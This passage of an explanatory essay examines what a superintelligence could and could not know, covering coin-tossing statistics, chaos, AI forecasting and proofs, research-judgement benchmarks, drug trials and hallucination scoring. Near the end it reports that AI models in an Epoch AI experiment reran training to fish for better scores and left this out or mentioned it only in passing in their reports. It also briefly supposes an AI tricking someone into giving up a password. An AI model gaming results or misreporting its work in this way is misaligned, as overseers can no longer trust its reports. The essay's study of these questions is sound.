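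Yudkowsky's claim is easiest to defend if it means only that general relativity would be on the system's list of possible theories. titotal mentions this reading and compares it to mathematicians playing with shapes in 57 dimensions. A superintelligence probably would think of the equations of general relativity, but it would also think of a great many others that fit the frames equally well. It could not rely on any of them to build something or predict an orbit.

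The people in Yudkowsky's story also start with large advantages. They already have their own physics and mathematics, and they have ten years to think about each picture before the next arrives. In a 2024 animated version of *That Alien Message*, which Yudkowsky reviewed, the narrator adds that the humans assumed the aliens' physical laws would be simple. One critic replied that the humans have a whole universe to compute and experiment with, while an AI has only the hardware people give it.

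In 2022, *Contest: An Alien Message* gave readers of LessWrong, a website where Yudkowsky's essays appear, two weeks to work out what had produced a file of unexplained binary data. They needed two days. But one of them was disappointed to find that the file used an ordinary computer format for numbers, which is much easier to decode than an alien one.

### Telling two coins apart

The argument about the apple is hard to settle because nobody can list every possible theory. When there are only two hypotheses, mathematicians can calculate how much evidence any reasoner needs.

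Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time. A reasoner sees a fixed number of tosses and must say which it is, with no more than a 5% chance of error either way. In 27,000 tosses, the fair coin gives 13,500 heads on average and the biased one 13,770. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 82. The best rule is to say "biased" above 13,635 heads, which is halfway between the two averages and about 1.64 standard deviations from each. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie beyond that point, so the reasoner will be wrong 5% of the time with either coin.

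The number of tosses needed is roughly 2.7 ÷ (difference in the chance of heads)².

| Chance of heads for the biased coin | Tosses needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 270 |
| 51% | 27,000 |
| 50.1% | 2.7 million |

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time, and someone must decide which from 10,000 tosses. A student who counts the heads and picks 51% if there are more than 5,050 will be wrong about 16% of the time. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other way of using the same tosses can lower one error rate without raising the other, so a superintelligence would also be wrong about 16% of the time. Being allowed to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough reduces the average number of tosses needed for 5% errors to about 13,000, and mathematicians have proved that no method can achieve that error rate with fewer on average.

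These limits apply only to evidence from counting how often the coin lands heads. A superintelligence might also examine the coin's shape or watch how it leaves the thumb. In a discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter points out that a robot could use the better evidence from a high-speed camera to predict a toss that is random to everyone else in the room.

Yudkowsky accepts that superintelligence has limits. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of very advanced aliens estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their estimate would not be exactly right, but people could not tell whether it was too high or too low, because the aliens would already have allowed for any bias that people could spot. Similarly, a superintelligence will misjudge one coin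 in 20, and nobody who has seen only the same tosses can say which.

### When small errors grow

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so even a reasoner who knows the laws perfectly soon can't predict what will happen. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this to argue that performance on some tasks has a low limit, however intelligent the reasoner. Their main example is the weather. They say that a detailed forecast for more than about ten days ahead is worse than a guess based on the historical averages for that place.

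Better measurements help surprisingly little:

extra days of forecast = days for errors to double × log₂(how many times better the measurements are)

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Extending it by another 20 days takes measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones. The gains are probably smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. A superintelligence limited to today's instruments could improve the forecasting model and the calculation, but it could not recover details that nobody measured.

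Heninger (2023) works through a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round posts. The posts have a radius of 2 centimetres and are 5 centimetres apart. When the ball hits a curved post, two slightly different paths leave at different angles and spread apart before they reach the next one. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least

2 × distance between posts ÷ radius = 2 × 5 ÷ 2 = 5

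Suppose a player places the ball to within the width of an atom, or 10^−10 metres. After 12 bounces the uncertainty is 5^12 times as large, or 2.4 centimetres, so the player can't predict whether the ball will hit the next post or miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out much more precision than this, since fixing the position more exactly makes the speed less certain. A player who could place the ball only to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict its path for three or four bounces, so being a million times more precise adds fewer than nine bounces.

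Heninger and Johnson note that some features of a chaotic system stay predictable. For example, we know what July in Paris is usually like, even though we can't forecast the temperature on a particular day next July. A superintelligence might find such regularities that people have missed. In some systems, however, the averages themselves change chaotically.

### Steering without predicting

Heninger concluded that somebody who can't predict a system can't plan a strategy that works consistently. This is the weakest part of the argument, and pinball is a good counterexample. As Heninger observes, professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that return it to them, so it rarely enters the part of the board where its path is unpredictable. A reviewer in the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* quotes Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, as saying that professionals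 can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired.

Fast corrections can also replace long forecasts. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but simple control systems hold it in place by reacting before small disturbances grow. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, which normally swings unpredictably but can be held upright by shaking it rapidly. The essay adds that the argument from chaos would also imply that people can't plan successfully, yet they do so in the same unpredictable world.

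Chaos rules out some extravagant stories about superintelligence. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes one in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes somebody's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends with the AI controlling tiny factories. No system could plan such a chain in advance, because at some link an uncertainty too small to measure would change the result. A plan is much less vulnerable if the system can watch what happens and intervene again. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their efforts daily.

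AI Impacts also applies the argument to people. Activity in networks of neurons can be chaotic, with errors growing large in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of a brain might soon behave differently from the original. AI Impacts infers that a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people than some writers expect. It couldn't test a speech on an exact simulation of one listener and rely on the result. But a good salesman can persuade people without such a simulation, by relying on habits that many people share and watching the customer's face as he talks.

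### An extra day of warning

Hurricane forecasts had not yet reached the limits that chaos sets on their accuracy. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its AI model predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead about as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. Progress of that size normally takes meteorologists about a decade.

The model has also done well in live use. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September it had predicted storms' paths better than any other publicly available model that year, and better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, according to Meszaros (2026),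 in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Human forecasters still make the decisions, as the title of eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) indicates.

If errors double every two days, forecasting one day further ahead is equivalent to cutting the starting error by about 30%. DeepMind achieved something comparable without better satellites, by changing how a computer uses weather data. But AI weather models learn from decades of past observations, so this is not an example of learning from little evidence. It suggests that people had not used all the useful information in a very large body of data, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the gain was one day, not one month.

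### Questions that need no observations

The axioms and definitions of mathematics already determine the answers to many open questions, just as the rules of chess determine the result of perfect play. More thought can therefore be enough to answer them, and in 2026 AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

One was the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published a proof by its models in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians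 had settled it in three dimensions only the year before.

Another problem was how quickly a computer can multiply two matrices, which are square grids of numbers. For grids with n rows, the method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. Researchers had spent decades reducing the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected that the best possible value was 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. With 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, although the actual number of steps also depends on constants that the exponent doesn't include.

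The second proof gives a faster method with an exponent of 2.25 and a lower bound showing that no method can have a smaller exponent. By reasoning, researchers found a better method than they had and also ruled out the one many of them had hoped for. No experiment could have established the lower bound, because it covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

The models had learned from a vast amount of existing mathematics, and they would have had a much harder time if they had needed to reinvent calculus first. But human experts had access to that knowledge too and had not found these proofs. Because the experts' difficulty was with reasoning, the proofs are much stronger evidence than the apple example of how much a better reasoner could get from what people already know.

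### Weaknesses in cryptography

Results from pure reasoning can have immediate practical effects. Much of internet encryption uses published methods and depends on the assumption that certain calculations would take an attacker far too long. For most of these methods, nobody has proved the assumption. An ingenious enough attacker might find a shortcut by reasoning from the published method, without any new facts about the world.

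On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that the weaknesses affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

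Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) relays a report that the weaknesses do not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks and other financial firms use online. Even so, the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. OpenAI and Anthropic also moved up their switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027. The weaknesses do not affect those newer standards.

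## What would a superintelligence still not know or get wrong?

Finding the encryption weaknesses took no new facts about the world, but most practical questions need them, such as whether a drug is safe or what a company plans to do next year. A superintelligence could search for missing facts, ask people or run experiments. Gaps in its knowledge would matter less if it could fill them quickly and cheaply, but people who have thought hard about this disagree about how fast it could do so.

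### How much can thinking replace?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that enough intelligence makes up for a shortage of other resources. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would probably beat anyone weaker than a master even if he gave up a rook at the start. A clever investigator also needs less data. Finding one faulty part among a million by testing each part separately takes about 500,000 tests on average. If one test can check a whole group of parts, halving the number of suspects each time takes only 20. On this view, a superintelligence would soon have the facts it needed, because it would ask better questions and find ways to answer them with less data.

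The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone solves problems "thinkism". In his essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Biologists need experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. A computer can simulate a cell faster than a real one lives, but somebody must still check the simulation against real cells, which means waiting for them.

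Kelly may underestimate how much the existing research contains, though he is right that thought cannot speed up a cell. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a connection between two sets of papers. One reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The other, which did not cite the first, reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers react painfully to cold, tend to have thick blood. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. A superintelligence might find thousands of such connections, but doctors would still have to test them.

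Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects much more from AI than Kelly does, but he also thinks factors other than intelligence will limit it. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks extra intelligence can add little when something else is scarce, just as an extra worker adds little to a farm that is short of land. Particle physicists, for example, already have more theories than they can test, and greater intelligence would hardly help them choose without data from a bigger accelerator.

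Amodei expects AI to help biology a great deal, because it could design experiments and invent instruments as well as analyse results. He guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. That is still far slower than a scenario Kelly quotes, in which an AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders some by email and has them assembling into tiny machines within days. Those who expect more than Amodei does ask how he can be sure that a superintelligence would find no way around the delays. Nobody can be sure, but a superintelligence could find a way around them only if one exists.

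Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and institutions change. They also consider how institutions could be changed. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to know whether computer simulations could do some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

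Their argument is mainly about how fast society will change, but it also applies to what a system can find out. Many useful facts are in company files, hospital records and people's heads, and a system can't learn them unless the owners share them. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes mostly from having enough authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. One reader replied that thousands of copies of an AI model could cooperate with one another. That would help them divide up the work, but copies that have read the same documents all lack the same facts.

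### Fewer experiments, better chosen

Researchers have begun to use AI research to measure how far good judgement can replace experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on a powerful chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

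Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, so it could match in about 17 hours of computing what took an expert 40. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only eight problems. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, or about 35 to nine hours. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have risen much more slowly.

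Better judgement therefore cut the computing by more than half, but the model still needed experiments. These ran on computers and gave results within hours, but a biologist who chose experiments equally well would still have to wait for the cells.

The models in TasteVal did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of that skill by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for a coin toss. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write research proposals from literature that stopped in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but differed much more in their concrete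 approaches. Both tests treat human choices as correct, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could score badly.

Epoch AI, a research group, set two models a harder task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). They had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had not seen the researchers' paper, had no internet access, and could each use 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 found nothing useful.

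Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true score. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention them in its own.

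Newer models still failed to match the paper's results, even though their training text probably included the paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the published method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method but dropped it after several bad results.

Epoch's result looks much worse for AI than TasteVal's, but the two tests measure different things. TasteVal fixes the problem and measures how efficiently a model reaches a given score. Epoch's test requires a new idea and compares it with one that human researchers had already found to work. Many human teams with the same budget would probably have failed too, but failed attempts don't produce famous papers to use as comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers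 that AI agents wrote.

### A drug that still needs trials

AI has so far shortened some parts of drug development, as it did for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein for the drug to block and to design the molecule. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, getting from the protein to a candidate drug ready for further testing took about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years. The discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, also describes tests in animals and a safety trial with 78 healthy volunteers.

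A trial with 71 patients came next. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could forcibly breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. That is encouraging, but the trial split its patients among several doses and a placebo, so each group was small and luck may explain part of the difference.

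In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in a larger trial had taken the drug. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), the trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals for 52 weeks. It therefore can't finish before September 2027. Even if AI had designed the molecule overnight, patients would get it only about 18 months sooner.

A superintelligence could shorten trials by designing better drugs. As with the two coins, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs roughly a quarter as many. Amodei says in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work.

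But a large benefit doesn't make rare harms easier to find. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 320 people has a 73% chance of having no such injuries. A one-year trial also can't reveal a harm that takes five years to develop. To predict such harms without waiting, a superintelligence would need a very good model of the human body that had already been checked against real patients.

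### Mistakes in the record

A system that has read nearly everything has also read many mistakes. It could correct some of them by comparing sources. Gobet and Simon, for example, corrected what textbooks said about chess masters' memory by combining the results of earlier experiments.

The system would also have to notice when many sources rely on the same evidence. Suppose a laboratory reports a result that is three times as likely if a theory is true as if it is false. Ten independent reports of this kind multiply the odds in the theory's favour by 3^10, or about 59,000. Ten articles that repeat one laboratory's report multiply the odds by only three.

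Sometimes the records are enough to expose a fraud. A superintelligence with Samuel Soal's telepathy data could probably have found the manipulation decades before Betty Markwick did. If Soal had burned his records, the superintelligence would have had to decide how far to trust him, as Turing did.

Records can also make a system look more accurate than it is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the program was partly predicting what doctors had already worked out. A better reasoner might have spotted this in the records, but only if they showed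 when each prescription was written.

### Facts that are recent, private or lost

Recent public facts are the easiest missing facts to get, because a search will usually find them. Private facts are harder. A random password of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, so a computer making a trillion guesses a second would need about 300 million years on average to find it. Reasoning can't narrow down the guesses, because nothing else implies the password. But a superintelligence might get it in a minute by tricking its owner into typing it on a fake website.

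Some facts are hard to get even from people who want to help, because skilled workers often can't explain everything they do. The engineers who built PUFF, for example, had to question a specialist to work out its rules. A superintelligence could interview far more specialists than any team of engineers, and might also learn by watching them work.

Nobody recorded most of what happened in the past, but some of it left traces. Tree rings preserve information about rainfall centuries ago, and a superintelligence could probably get more from them than people have. But a particular farmer's breakfast one morning in 1350 almost certainly left no usable trace. There are no records or traces of the future to search, and, as Heninger and Johnson argue, chaos limits how much of it anybody can calculate.

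### Why models guess

Missing facts do less harm if a system indicates that it lacks them. But language models often produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these to both pre-training and the way developers score models afterwards.

Language models would hallucinate even if all their training text were true. For example, a model can't work out a missing birthday by reasoning. When a prompt asks for one, the model still produces a date, because in its training text a date usually comes next. Kalai's group shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear only once can be used to estimate how many facts the text leaves out, an idea that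 goes back to Turing. Similarly, a naturalist who has caught many species only once has probably missed many others.

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can then only help. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above some threshold, t, and charging them for errors:

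penalty for a wrong answer = t ÷ (1 − t)

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

| Chance that a guess is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI reported in 2025 that o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, while a smaller version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong and mostly declined to answer the rest. If only right answers count, o4-mini does slightly better. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the GPT-5 model scores −4.

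The testing company Artificial Analysis deducts one point for each wrong answer in AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions scored from −100 to 100. When it introduced the test in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Those models are now well behind the best, so the scores show how common confident guessing was then, not today.

Penalties like this reward calibration, which means being right about 80% of the time when claiming to be 80% sure. A calibrated system can still be ignorant, but people can tell when not to rely on it. A superintelligence would probably be well calibrated on the kinds of questions whose answers it had often seen, such as the next day's weather. Calibrating it on questions that nobody has settled would be harder. Kelvin gave a wide range for the age of the Earth, but he had no record of similar estimates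 from which to judge how often such ranges were wrong.

### Checking the work of a better reasoner

Yudkowsky and Soares call a reasoner "epistemically efficient" relative to a group of people if those people can't predict any of its mistakes. For example, if aliens estimated the number of atoms in the Sun, people couldn't predict how the estimate would be wrong. Most people also can't predict errors in the price of a popular share. Someone who buys Nintendo shares because he loves Super Mario has no advantage, because the sellers know about Super Mario too.

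People should therefore not expect to spot a superintelligence's mistakes in reasoning, but efficiency also depends on who has which facts. Yudkowsky and Soares mention friends who made money by predicting, before other investors did, how COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. A nurse who knows that a thermometer is broken can likewise predict how a superintelligence that has seen only the chart will misjudge the patient.

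When a superintelligence gives surprising advice, people are therefore more likely to find a mistake in its premises than in its logic. Anybody with the right cancer statistics could correct the reasoner who answered 53%, even without knowing Bayes' rule. Even in mathematics, where the Lean proof checker can confirm every step of a proof that no person can follow, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. When nobody can check the premises directly, an experiment can test the conclusion, as the Mayo Clinic's trials did with Pauling's.

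People could also underestimate a system because it doesn't know a subject. Suppose a very capable model that has never read any law would fail a law exam 95% of the time, and a weak model would fail 99% of the time. Failing the exam then multiplies the odds that a model is weak by only about 1.04. Giving the model the law books and testing it again would reveal much more about its ability.

For similar reasons, a capable system may work out a fact that was withheld from it. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an American economist at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know which metal the military was using in its new hydrogen bombs. The answer was secret, so he looked at the share prices of companies that produced the likely metals. One lithium producer's shares had soared, and he correctly concluded that the metal was lithium. RAND soon withdrew his paper. Developers who filter dangerous material out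 of training text face the same difficulty whenever the missing facts have visible consequences. Withholding a random password is safer because nobody can infer it from other information.

Checking premises works best when a system is mistaken but reports honestly. In Epoch's experiment, both models recognised that their reruns would inflate the scores, and people had to examine the records to find out how much the reruns had contributed. Epoch could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. More knowledge or better reasoning would reduce the confusion, but neither determines a system's goals, including whether it aims to tell people the truth.
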